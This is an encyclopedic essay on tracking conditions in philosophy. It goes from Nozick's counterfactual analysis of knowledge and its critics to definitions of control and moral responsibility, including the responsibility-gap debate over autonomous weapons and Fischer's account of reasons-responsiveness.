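# Tracking conditions for control and moral responsibility: from Nozick to military robots and other autonomous systems

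## Responsibility, control and the problem of machines that decide

A tracking condition requires that one thing would be present if another were present, and absent if the other were absent. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used such conditions in 1981 to say when a person knows something. Other philosophers have since used them to say when a person controls something. Control matters in ethics because, on a widely held view, people are morally responsible only for what they control. Some of this work concerns autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human decision. Similar questions about control and responsibility arise for self-driving vehicles and other systems that act with no human at the controls.

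In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) describes a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone comes upon a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, wrongly classifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them. If a human had been controlling the drone remotely, that person would have decided to strike and would probably be responsible for the bombing. Here the drone made the decision, if only in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. Since no human decided to strike and the commander had ordered something else, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for the soldiers' deaths.

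### Responsibility and its conditions

A commander has forward-looking responsibilities, or duties, such as keeping the risk to civilians low. The question about the surrendering soldiers is backward-looking. It is whether the commander's part in what happened entitles other people to respond to her in certain ways. Her having been one of the causes would not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. One may doubt that he is morally responsible for the explosion, or at least that he deserves blame, even though he caused it.

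These responses differ in kind. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), distinguished three conceptions of responsibility, which Himmelreich treats as three aspects of a single practice. Attributability concerns what an action shows about a person's character or commitments. We might conclude, for example, that the commander is callous. Accountability concerns the regard she showed for others, and it is what makes resentment and blame fitting. Answerability concerns her reasons. Other people may ask her to justify what she did, and she owes them a reply.

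Philosophers disagree about whether these are separate. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her account of answerability is useful even to those who reject that claim. A person is answerable for something if it makes sense to demand that she justify it, which it would not for her height or heartbeat. She may have a good reply to the demand, and a commander who fully justifies her action is answerable but not blameworthy. Himmelreich works mainly with answerability, which makes his task easier because he can find the commander responsible without showing that she did anything wrong. He still does not regard answerability as trivial, since it can oblige her to explain herself and perhaps to apologise for the harm.

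Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to be morally responsible for something. She must have had control over it (the control condition), and she must have known, or been able to foresee, what she was bringing about (the epistemic condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with a man, John, who presses a button on a wall and so starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame, unless his ignorance was his own fault (he might have walked past a large warning sign). Yet in a plain sense Mary's fall was under his control, because she would fall if he pressed the button and would not if he left it alone. So a person can meet the control condition, at least in this sense,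 and fail the epistemic one.

Both conditions are disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control rather than a separate requirement. Others drop the control condition. Smith holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what is worth doing or caring about, including spontaneous attitudes and many unintentional omissions. The argument that follows assumes that responsibility requires control. Himmelreich rejects the argument but grants this assumption.

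### The responsibility gap argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses learning machines in general. Matthias observes that a machine's operating manual ordinarily specifies how it will behave, so an operator can handle it predictably and accepts responsibility for the consequences by switching it on. If the machine departs from its specification, we hold the manufacturer responsible instead. This practice is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since it left the factory. Better engineering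 could not have removed the fault beforehand either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which no human has enough control to take responsibility for them.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the thought to weapons and went through the candidates for responsibility one at a time. In his version of the bombing the machine makes no mistake. It kills the surrendering soldiers deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Himmelreich's reconstruction of the argument covers both versions and proceeds by elimination:

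1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it.
2. The machine is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible for the bombing.
3. The commander had no control, or too little, over whether the machine bombed these soldiers.
4. So the commander is not responsible for the bombing.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So no one is responsible for the bombing.

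Matthias discusses only the humans, but Sparrow also claims that the machine is not a moral agent. He argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that we can punish only something able to suffer in a way that would make us feel remorse if we later found it innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

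Sparrow also rules out the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly for him, a machine that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Other writers have proposed developers or politicians as the responsible parties, so the claim that no candidate remains can be challenged in several ways. Himmelreich sets those candidates aside and concentrates on the commander.

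Sparrow concedes that unpredictability alone does not excuse the commander. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. In his view, an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its targets, so the orders it receives influence its actions but do not determine them. He compares it to a child soldier, who acts on his own decisions, is too young to bear full responsibility for them, and is not under his commander's control.

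Thomas Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from the comparison. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, and negligent people are responsible for the results. This is surely right about Kony. It helps less with a commander who deploys a well-tested weapon with due care, because she has not been negligent. Simpson and Müller also accept that some failures of engineered systems leave no one to blame. If the commander is still responsible for the bombing, it must be for some reason other than negligence.

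That no one is responsible for a harm does not yet make a gap. Floods kill people, and no one is responsible for the deaths. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole; we blame nobody and society bears the cost. Himmelreich found no definition in the literature that separates the troubling cases from these, so he proposed one. On his definition there is such a gap when, and only when, three things are true together:

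1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. had it been the action of a human person, that person would be responsible for it.

He uses "merely minimal agent" to mean one that can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. A flood does none of these things, so it is not a minimal agent. The comparison with a human explains why something seems to be missing, since we had grounds to hold someone responsible but there is no one we can hold responsible.

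Himmelreich worries that the definition is too broad, because animals are also merely minimal agents. If a bear kills a hiker, no one is responsible, but a human who did the same would be, so by the definition the bear has created a responsibility gap. Few people will think this shows that anything is wrong with the moral order. He thinks the example raises the question of why such gaps are bad at all, and he assumes only for the sake of argument that they are bad in the case of weapons.

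Sparrow answers that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that his relatives are entitled to learn who that was and what their reasons were. It would therefore be unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible for its killings. This reasoning applies to armies but not to bears, since it rests on what people who wage war owe to those they kill. One could accordingly narrow the definition to agents that humans send to act for them, which would still include the drone but exclude the bear.

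A definition of control can help assess only one of the premises, the claim that the commander lacked control over the bombing. One can check that claim once it is clear what control consists in and which outcome is meant. Whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on other matters, such as suffering and punishment, and a theory of responsibility has to settle whether responsibility requires control at all.

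Sparrow asserts the premise without defining the term. Matthias comes closer to a definition, holding that a person has control in the relevant sense only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. This makes the epistemic condition part of control, so an unpredictable machine is uncontrolled by definition. If we keep the two conditions separate, much of his evidence, such as the fact that nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, concerns what people could foresee. Himmelreich doubts that the argument could be rebuilt on foreseeability, because any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes mistake its target.

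His own reply is that the commander controls a wider range of possible results, which includes the bombing. This depends on a definition of control with two conditionals: the outcome would occur if she gave a certain order, and would not occur if she did not. Nozick's account of knowledge has the same form. Judging either proposal requires knowing when such conditionals are true.

### When a counterfactual conditional is true

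A counterfactual conditional states what would be the case if something else were the case. Suppose a visitor presses a doorbell and it rings. Most of us would accept the counterfactual "If she had not pressed it, it would not have rung." The "if" of elementary logic cannot capture what we accept, because a conditional of that kind is true whenever its first part is false. Since the visitor did press the bell, on that reading it would also be true that if she had not pressed it, the house would have burned down.

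Philosophers therefore explain counterfactuals by means of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might have been. The actual world is one of them, and the others resemble it to a greater or lesser degree. On the account that David Lewis gave in *Counterfactuals* (1973), which has become the standard one, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in those worlds that are most similar to the actual world among all the worlds in which A holds.[^]

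To evaluate the sentence about the doorbell, we set aside every world in which the visitor presses it. Of the remaining worlds, the most similar to ours are those in which she stands on the same step, the wiring is the same, and she keeps her hand in her pocket. The bell is silent in these worlds, so the sentence is true. In other worlds, she also keeps her hand in her pocket, but a short circuit sets off the bell at that moment. These worlds are less similar to ours, so they don't affect whether the sentence is true.

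On this account, a conditional is true whenever both of its parts are actually true. Suppose that A and B both hold. No other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world is to itself, so the actual world is the most similar world in which A holds. B holds there too, so "if A were so, B would be so" is true, whether or not A has anything to do with B and however easily B might have failed to occur.

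Suppose the doorbell now has a loose wire, so that it rings on only one press in ten. The visitor presses it and, by luck, it rings. On Lewis's account, it is true that if she were to press the bell, it would ring, because she did press it and it did ring. It is also true that if she were not to press it, it would not ring. If the truth of these two conditionals were enough for control, she would control whether the bell rings, even though it fails nine times out of ten.

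Himmelreich points out that the same holds for orders. On the standard semantics, the conditional linking the order to the outcome is true whenever the commander gives the order and the outcome occurs. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, she gave an order and the drone bombed them. If they would have lived had she given none, both conditionals are true, and she had control over the bombing of these particular men, however unlikely it was that the drone would find them and misjudge what it found. That would refute the responsibility gap argument far too easily, and Sparrow could fairly object that such control is indistinguishable from luck. Himmelreich therefore requires the outcome to follow the order in all relevantly similar situations. Nozick had already required something similar for a belief to count as knowledge.

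## Nozick's tracking condition for knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone meets all three conditions but does not seem to know, because the belief is true only by luck. Nozick (1988) gives an example of this kind in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter of his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Two people are in his office, and he has plenty of evidence that the first owns a Ford, so he concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. The first person does not own one at the moment, but the second, a stranger, does. Nozick's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it is not knowledge.

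One response is to require that the fact cause the belief. Adams (2005), in *Tracking Theories of Knowledge*, traces the tracking theories back to a proposal of this sort that Alvin Goldman made in 1967. This requirement handles the Ford case, since the stranger's car had no part in producing Nozick's belief. Nozick rejected it, partly because it leaves little room for knowledge of mathematics or ethics, and partly because a fact can cause a belief without giving anyone knowledge. Suppose that a man has spent his life floating in a tank, oblivious to his surroundings, while psychologists stimulate his brain. One day they stimulate it so that he believes he is floating in a tank and having his brain stimulated. His situation is part of the cause of his belief, but he does not know that he is in it.

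### The four conditions

Nozick replaced the causal requirement with two counterfactual conditionals. Let S be any person and p any proposition, and write B(p) for "S believes that p", ¬ for "not", and □→ for the counterfactual "if … were so, … would be so". S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p: ¬p □→ ¬B(p).
4. If p were true, S would believe that p: p □→ B(p).

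Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Nozick says that a belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. His analysis drops the requirement that the belief be justified, and a person can track a truth without being able to say how.

The sensitivity condition rules out the belief about the Ford as knowledge. In the worlds most similar to ours where nobody in the office owns a Ford, the first person is just as he actually is, and the stranger either has no Ford or is somewhere else. Nozick would have the same evidence in those worlds, because it concerns the first person, and would still believe that someone in the office owns a Ford.

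Whether a belief is sensitive can depend on surroundings the believer is unaware of. In an example Nozick takes from other philosophers, Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations that look just like barns from the road, he does not know this, because if the real barn had not been there, he might well have been looking at an imitation, which he would also have believed was a barn. If the only imitations are in another country, his belief is sensitive and he may well know, although his evidence is the same.

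The man in the tank shows why Nozick needed a fourth condition. His belief is sensitive, because outside the tank he would not have believed that he was in one. But the psychologists could easily have given him the false belief that he was not in a tank. His belief therefore fails the fourth condition, which requires that if he were in the tank, he would believe that he was.

### How far adherence reaches

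On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the fourth condition, adherence, would add nothing. It is applied only when p is true and S believes it, and on that account any conditional with two true parts is true, so the man in the tank would meet it. Nozick rejected this consequence. He gave the example of a photon that is emitted and goes to the left. It does not follow that if it were emitted, it would go to the left.

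He therefore read the fourth condition as requiring S to believe that p in the actual world and in the other close worlds in which p is true. Sensitivity also covers more than one world, but only the nearest worlds in which p is false. Nozick used possible worlds as an illustration and did not commit himself to any theory of them. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington 2020) describes the two conditions together as requiring a stable causal relation between fact and belief, one that would survive minor changes in the circumstances.

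The verdicts depend on how minor the changes have to be. In Gilbert Harman's example, a country's dictator is killed and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later all the media falsely deny the story, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or suspends judgement. One man does not hear it and still correctly believes that the dictator is dead. According to Nozick, he does not know this, because he would have believed the denial if he had heard it. That verdict assumes that the worlds in which he hears it are close. If he had spent the week alone on a boat without a radio, those worlds would have been further away, and it is less clear whether he would have known. Baumann notes in *Nozick's defense of closure* that Nozick says very little about what makes a world close. Himmelreich's phrase "relevantly similar situations" leaves the same question open.

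### The grandmother and the method

A grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and believes that he is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her that he was well, to spare her the upset, and she would still believe it. Her belief is therefore not sensitive, yet she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him.

The family's lie plays no part in what actually happens. It is an idle backup, and Barrington points out that the case is one of pre-emption: one factor produces the belief, while another would have produced it otherwise. Nozick responded by holding fixed the method, M, by which the person came to believe. The two conditionals become:

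3. If p were false and S used M to settle the question, M would not lead S to believe that p.
4. If p were true and S used M to settle the question, M would lead S to believe that p.

The grandmother's method is to look at her grandson. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill. What she would believe if her family reassured her is no longer relevant, because listening to them is a different method. Adherence, the condition that if p were true, one would believe it, must also be restricted to a method. If a passer-by walks under my window while I am facing away, I may not notice. Adams and Clarke remark in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke* that without some reference to a method, only God could satisfy this condition.

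The grandmother's method could be described as using her eyesight, looking at her grandson, or looking at an object some twenty feet away. Nozick gives no principle for choosing among such descriptions, and Barrington shows that the choice matters. Suppose that if the boy were unwell, he would be sitting with a book and she would think he was well. Then looking at him is not a sensitive method, although she still seems to know that he is well when she sees him racing about. We might narrow the method to watching him play outside, but perhaps an unwell grandson would play listlessly in the sandpit and she would think he was tired. If we narrow it further to watching him race about, we have to imagine a boy who is ill but races about anyway, and she could not tell him from a healthy one. A broad description of the method again includes backup ways of forming her belief, while a very narrow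 one holds her evidence fixed, so that she could not have seen that he was ill.

John Williams and Neil Sinhababu imagine a clock built to run backwards between four and five o'clock. At four its hands jump to five and then move steadily back. A man wakes at exactly 4:30, looks at the clock, and correctly believes that it is 4:30. Had it been 4:31, the clock would have shown 4:29, so he would not have believed that it was 4:30. His belief seems to be sensitive, though he hardly knows the time. Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017) reply in *Methods Matter* that the method must be reliable for a range of related beliefs, and that reading this clock yields a false belief at every other moment of the hour. This requirement is sensible, but it is stronger than Nozick's conditions as worded, which mention only the one proposition p.

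### A belief with two supports

The family's lie never had any effect on the grandmother, but in another of Nozick's cases two methods are both at work. A father is convinced that his son is innocent of a crime because he has faith in him. He then sees a conclusive demonstration of the son's innocence in court, which also convinces him. Either would have been enough alone, so his belief is overdetermined. He tracks the truth via the courtroom demonstration but not via faith, since he would have had the same faith in a guilty son. Relativising the conditions to a method lets us assess each method separately, but it leaves open whether the father knows.

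Nozick's answer, which Clarke and colleagues call his outweighing account, depends on the relative strength of the methods. A person knows that p if he believes it via a method that meets the conditions, and that method outweighs any other methods behind his belief that do not meet them. Which method outweighs the other depends on what he would believe if they conflicted. If the father would have gone on believing in his son's innocence even if the son had been guilty and the trial had shown it, faith outweighs the evidence, and he does not know that his son is innocent, even though he has seen it proved. A father who would have accepted proof of guilt does know, even if faith alone would have convinced him had there been no trial.

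So a belief can be overdetermined and still be knowledge. It matters what the person would believe if one support were removed or if the two conflicted, and these are different tests. *Philosophical Explanations* describes the father as convinced by both methods. *A Makeover of the Pure Causal Theory of Knowledge* compares him with a father whom only the courtroom demonstration convinces, with his faith as a backup. The second father is in the grandmother's position, and the paper concludes that he knows and the first does not, because the son's innocence causes only the second father's belief. Many people will share these intuitions, but both men have seen the same proof, and both might have believed a guilty son innocent. They differ only in which process produces the belief, and that may be hard to establish even for the fathers themselves.

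### Barns, rubbish chutes and closure

Saul Kripke attacked Nozick's theory in a paper that circulated for decades before it was published in 2011. In his best-known example, the countryside again contains imitation barns, but nobody can make a red one. Peg is looking at a real red barn. Her belief that there is a red barn in front of her is sensitive, since no imitation could have given her that belief. Her belief that there is a barn in front of her is not sensitive, because a white imitation might have stood there and deceived her. Nozick's conditions therefore imply that she knows that there is a red barn but does not know that there is a barn.

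Adams and Clarke reply that Kripke has neglected the method by which Peg forms her beliefs. She formed both beliefs from the look of a red barn, and that look would never have led her to mistake an imitation for a barn. They answer the objection that a "red-barn method" is contrived by pointing out that animals use methods this specific, since a stickleback identifies its rivals in the mating season by a red marking. Baumann regards the exchange as a stalemate because Nozick's defenders and critics can each describe the method in a way that supports their own verdict on whether Peg knows, and neither side has an argument for preferring its description.

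Redescribing the method does not help with an example that Ernest Sosa published in 1999. A woman who lives high up in an apartment building drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. We would naturally say that she knows this. If the bag were not going to reach the basement, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, which hardly ever happens. But because the snag would happen after she let go, she would still use the same method and hold the same belief, so her belief is not sensitive.

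One reply is to deny that she knows the bag will arrive, and say she knows only that it very probably will. Similarly, someone with a ticket in a fair lottery does not know that she will lose, however long the odds. But we would then know very little about the future. A second reply is that if the bag were not going to arrive, she would not have dropped it, and so would not have believed that it was on its way. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes a difference at one time and infers a difference earlier. Barrington shows that Nozick needs such counterfactuals. When I see lightning nearby and believe that I am about to hear thunder, my belief is knowledge on Nozick's account only if, were there to be no thunder, there would have been no lightning.

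Barrington also describes a case where this reply is not available. A nuclear bomb has wiped out a country in which the speaker's friend Frank was staying, and the speaker believes that Frank is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived by standing on his head in tin foil with a mouthful of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. A world in which Frank survived this way is much more like ours than one in which the bomb never fell. If Frank had survived this way, the speaker would still believe that he was dead. So the belief is insensitive, though it seems absurd to deny that it is knowledge.

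Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, which turns the conditional around: if S were to believe that p, p would be true. The woman's belief is safe because snags are so rare. Baumann notes that safety accounts have similar difficulties with closure, the principle that a person who knows p and competently infers q from it also knows q.

Nozick openly denied closure. He knows that he is sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, which entails that he is not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulates him to believe that he is in Jerusalem. If he were not on the chair, he would be standing up, in bed, or in a neighbouring town, and he would not believe that he was on it. If he were in the tank, he would still believe that he was not. The first belief is therefore sensitive and the second is not, although the first entails the second, because the nearest worlds in which a proposition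 is false may be quite different from the nearest worlds in which something it entails is false.

Nozick saw this as an advantage, because it explains what is right in scepticism and where it goes wrong. The sceptic relies on sensitivity to argue that we do not know that we are not in the tank, since we would believe the same thing if we were. The sceptic then appeals to closure to conclude that we do not know where we are sitting. Nozick replies that anyone who accepts the first step is not entitled to the second.

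Most philosophers have instead given up the theory. Even apart from scepticism, the theory has strange consequences. Nozick has to say that he can know that he is in Emerson Hall (the philosophy building at Harvard) and not a brain in a vat elsewhere, but cannot infer from this, and so come to know, that he is not a brain in a vat elsewhere.

Baumann defends Nozick with a rule for inference that Nozick himself proposed and that few commentators discuss. The rule mainly requires that if q were false, S would not believe the premise p, or would not infer q from it. Ordinary inferences pass this test, but the inference to "I am not in a tank" fails it. The test also rules out an inference in which someone reads 66 degrees off a thermometer, notes that it is 66 degrees and that the thermometer indicates 66, and concludes that the thermometer is right. She cannot come to know in this way that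 the thermometer is right, but unrestricted closure implies that she can. It seems that any plausible closure principle will need some restriction. But Baumann also finds cases in which Nozick's rule for inference and his conditions for knowledge conflict, and in those cases the rule is often more plausible.

### Probabilities instead of possible worlds

In *Tracking Truth* (2005), Sherrilyn Roush kept the idea of tracking and replaced the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. The third and fourth conditions become requirements that two probabilities be high:

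- P(¬B(p) | ¬p), the probability that S does not believe that p, given that p is false, and
- P(B(p) | p), the probability that S believes that p, given that p is true.

Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has an infection whenever a certain test is positive. The test is positive for 98 of every 100 infected patients and for 3 of every 100 others. The probability that the doctor does not believe a patient is infected, given that the patient is not, is then 0.97. The probability that the doctor believes a patient is infected, given that the patient is, is 0.98. Sosa's safety condition is closer to a third probability, that a patient is infected given that the doctor believes it, which also depends on how common the infection is. If one patient in a thousand has it, only about 3 per cent of the patients whom the doctor believes to be infected are.

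This version allows tracking to come in degrees and no longer requires us to say which world is nearest. We still have to decide what to treat as given when we assign the probabilities. In Sosa's case, for example, the probability that the woman does not believe the bag will arrive, given that it will not, is low if we take as given that she has dropped it. It may be high if we include the times when the bag is still in her kitchen.

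On Roush's account, people can also gain knowledge by competent inference from what they already know, whether or not they track the conclusion. Peg can therefore know that there is a barn by inferring it from her knowledge that there is a red one. Baumann correctly objects that this is no longer a pure tracking account, but the change seems worth making if the alternative is to deny that Peg knows there is a barn.

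### From knowledge to control

A definition of control can borrow the structure of Nozick's condition without inheriting all these problems. Closure is much less of a worry, because nobody expects a person who controls one outcome to control everything it entails. Nozick used the structure again for free action, and Himmelreich uses it in two conditionals that connect an order with an outcome. The first conditional, from order to outcome, has to hold across nearby worlds, as adherence does. Otherwise the visitor with the faulty doorbell would count as controlling whether it rings, even though, in Roush's terms, the probability of a ring given a press is only 0.1.

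The restriction to a method also has a counterpart for control. Suppose that a second officer would have given the same order if the commander had kept silent. The bombing would then have happened anyway, so the commander fails the second conditional for the same reason that the grandmother's belief was at first insensitive. A similar restriction would hold fixed the route from the commander's order to the bombing and ignore the other officer. Unlike the grandmother's method, which is a way of finding something out, this route runs through equipment and other people, so an account of control would have to specify which parts of it to hold fixed.

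Control, however, runs in the opposite direction from knowledge. Knowledge requires beliefs to follow the world. In a line of Roush's that Barrington quotes, "the world's state is the independent variable" and beliefs are the dependent ones. In control, the order is the independent variable and the world has to follow it.

The change of direction affects how we should read the conditionals. Imagine a chief who orders rain whenever he sees the barometer fall. On a backtracking reading, if he had not given the order, the barometer would not have fallen, and it would not have rained. The rain then tracks his orders perfectly, although he has no control over it. A common cause produces both the orders and the rain, just as lightning produces both the thunder and my belief that I am about to hear it. This is enough for my belief to count as knowledge, so Nozick has to allow backtracking. Anyone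 who defines control by the same two conditionals has to forbid it and ask whether it would still rain if the barometer fell but the chief gave no order.

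## Actions that track reasons

The commander's order is an action, and actions can track reasons. Suppose she sends the patrol because the region is dangerous, and would not have sent it if the region had been quiet. Her order then tracks one of her reasons. Her action depends on the reason, much as a person's belief depends on the facts when she knows something. Philosophers used this relation to explain responsibility for actions long before Himmelreich applied tracking to the outcomes of orders.

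### Nozick on free will

Nozick came to the idea through the problem of free will. If determinism is true, our actions result from causes that existed before we were born. If some actions have no cause, they are as random as the decay of a uranium atom. Philosophers often ask how we could punish people or hold them responsible in either case, which Nozick thought an important question but a side issue. He was troubled by an apparent loss of dignity, since on both views a person seems to be a place where things happen and not someone who originates them.

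Nozick observed that we don't mind our beliefs having causes. We want our beliefs to follow the facts, and the right causes can help them do so. Perhaps actions could be connected in the same way to what is right or best, and then it might not matter that they too have causes. This idea was one of the reasons he investigated knowledge.

*Meeting 7* (2019), a handout for a Harvard course on Nozick's book, reconstructs the conditions he arrived at. A person S tracks rightness in doing A if and only if:

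1. A is right.
2. S does A.
3. If A were not permitted, S would not do A.
4. If A were mandatory, S would do A.

No single meaning of "right" suits both of the last two conditions, so they need different words. Suppose two charities are equally deserving, so that I may give to either. I give to one but might easily have given to the other. If the fourth condition required me to give to the charity I chose whenever doing so was permitted, I would fail it, although nobody could criticise me. I would also fail the third condition if it required me not to give to that charity unless doing so was mandatory. In applying the conditions, we imagine different circumstances but keep morality the same. For instance, we ask what I would do if the charity were a fraud, not what I would do if fraud were acceptable.

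Nozick also tied the conditions to a motive, as he had tied knowledge to a method. Someone may do his duty after thinking hard about whether the action is right. If it had been wrong, the question would never have occurred to him and he would have done it anyway. He can still track rightness through the motive he acted on, provided that he would have refrained from a wrong action if he had considered it from the same motive.

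An action can meet all these conditions even if earlier causes determined it. Nozick nevertheless concluded that tracking value was "something we might be happy to have, but not free will". He also did not make it a condition of responsibility. It could hardly be one, because wrong actions fail the first condition, so nobody would be responsible for doing wrong. The handout suggests that Nozick had instead described moral worth, which is what makes a right action more than a lucky one. This seems correct, and it makes tracking rightness an ideal that responsible people often fall short of.

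### An intervener who does nothing

A theory of responsibility has to cover wrongdoers, so it needs a looser connection between reasons and actions. John Martin Fischer proposed one in a 1987 essay, later published in Polish as *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna* (Fischer 2021). He began with people we would not hold responsible. In one example, a hypnotist has made a man want to hit whoever is nearby when the telephone rings. When it rings, the man will hit his friend, however good his reasons not to. By contrast, someone who thinks it over and gives five per cent of her salary to a charity would have kept the money if she had discovered that the charity was misusing its funds.

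The obvious difference is that she could have done otherwise and he could not. But Harry Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided, using a type of example now called a Frankfurt case. In Fischer's version, a villain wants Brown to murder his neighbour and has put a device in Brown's brain. If Brown began to decide against the murder, the device would make him decide to commit it and carry it out. In fact Brown decides to commit the murder on his own, and the device only monitors him. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would be without the device.

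Some philosophers object that Brown did have an alternative, since he could at least have begun to decide against the murder. Fischer later called this a mere "flicker of freedom". It would only have triggered the device, not spared his neighbour. So the alternative exists, but it is not what makes Brown responsible. That seems to fit our actual practice, since when we blame Brown, we think about how he came to kill his neighbour, not about a hesitation he never had.

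Nozick's example of the grandmother raises the same difficulty. Her family's lie would have preserved her belief if her grandson had been ill, just as the device would have preserved Brown's decision if he had wavered. Fischer draws this comparison and adopts Nozick's remedy. He holds fixed the mechanism that actually produced the action, which in Brown's case is ordinary practical reasoning, and asks whether it would have responded to different reasons. The device would prevent Brown from responding to a good reason for sparing his neighbour, but it is a different mechanism from his ordinary reasoning, which can respond to such a reason.

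### The car with two sets of controls

Fischer and Mark Ravizza expanded the essay into a full theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they use a driving example to distinguish two kinds of control. Sally turns her car to the right. She has guidance control because she steers it there, and regulative control because she could also have steered it elsewhere. Now suppose she is in a driving-school car with a second set of controls. The instructor is happy for her to turn right but would have overridden any attempt to go another way. Sally turns right and he does nothing. She has guided the car exactly as before, but she could not have made it go anywhere else. She therefore has guidance control without regulative control, and according to Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility requires only guidance control.

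A definition of control by two conditionals gives a different verdict. The car would have gone to the right whatever Sally did, so whether it went to the right did not depend on her. Fischer and Ravizza need some other way to say what her control consists in. For actions, their answer is that the action must issue from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is suitably responsive to reasons. (They add further conditions for the consequences of actions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt the idea to machines.)

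### At what price would she stay at home?

Fischer first considered a demanding standard, strong reasons-responsiveness. An agent meets this standard if, were there sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism were operating, the agent would recognise the reason, choose in accordance with it, and act on the choice. An agent can fail at any of these steps. Someone with delusions may not recognise the reason, someone with a compulsion may recognise it but still choose against it, and someone else may choose in accordance with it but be unable to act on the choice.

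Fischer says that strong responsiveness fits actions to reasons as closely as Nozick's tracking fits them to value. He agrees with Nozick that a strongly responsive agent displays a virtue, but he denies that responsibility requires strong responsiveness. Suppose that Fischer goes to a basketball game, with good reason, on an evening when he has nothing else to do. If he had had an important deadline, he would have known that he should stay at home but would have gone anyway, out of weakness of will. He is surely still responsible for going. A clearer case is a thief who steals a book although he knows that it is wrong and that he will be caught. The thief is already ignoring sufficient reasons not to steal, and if responsibility required strong responsiveness, ignoring them would excuse him.

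Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only that there be some possible situation, with the same laws of nature, in which the same mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise. That situation need not closely resemble the actual one. For example, Fischer would have gone to the game despite a deadline, but not if the ticket had cost $1,000. Knowledge is stricter in this respect, because sensitivity concerns the nearest worlds in which the belief is false.

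Varying the ticket price shows how the standards differ. Suppose a fan pays $30 for her ticket and, because of her rent, any price of $100 or more would be sufficient reason to stay at home. The table gives three dispositions she might have.

| Her disposition | Prices she recognises as too high | Prices at which she stays at home | Highest standard she meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | $100 or more | $100 or more | Strong |
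| Weak-willed | $100 or more | $1,000 or more | Moderate |
| Eccentric | exactly $1,000 | exactly $1,000 | Weak |

If the price rose to $100, the prudent fan would stay at home. The weak-willed fan would admit that she could not afford it but would still go. She would also go at $500, but not at $1,000. The eccentric fan would stay at home only if the price were exactly $1,000, and would willingly pay $999 or $5,000. All three meet the weak standard because each would stay at home at some price.

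The eccentric fan hardly seems to understand what a price is. Ferdinand Schoeman gave Fischer a more violent example, in which a man kills passengers on the Staten Island ferry with a sabre and would have refrained only if he had believed that it was Friday, which he regards as a holy day. He meets the weak standard but seems too irrational to be responsible. Responding to more reasons of this kind would not make an agent seem more rational. In an example from Michael McKenna's *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005), Edwina would have refused to help Edward only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song, or had smelled of garlic.

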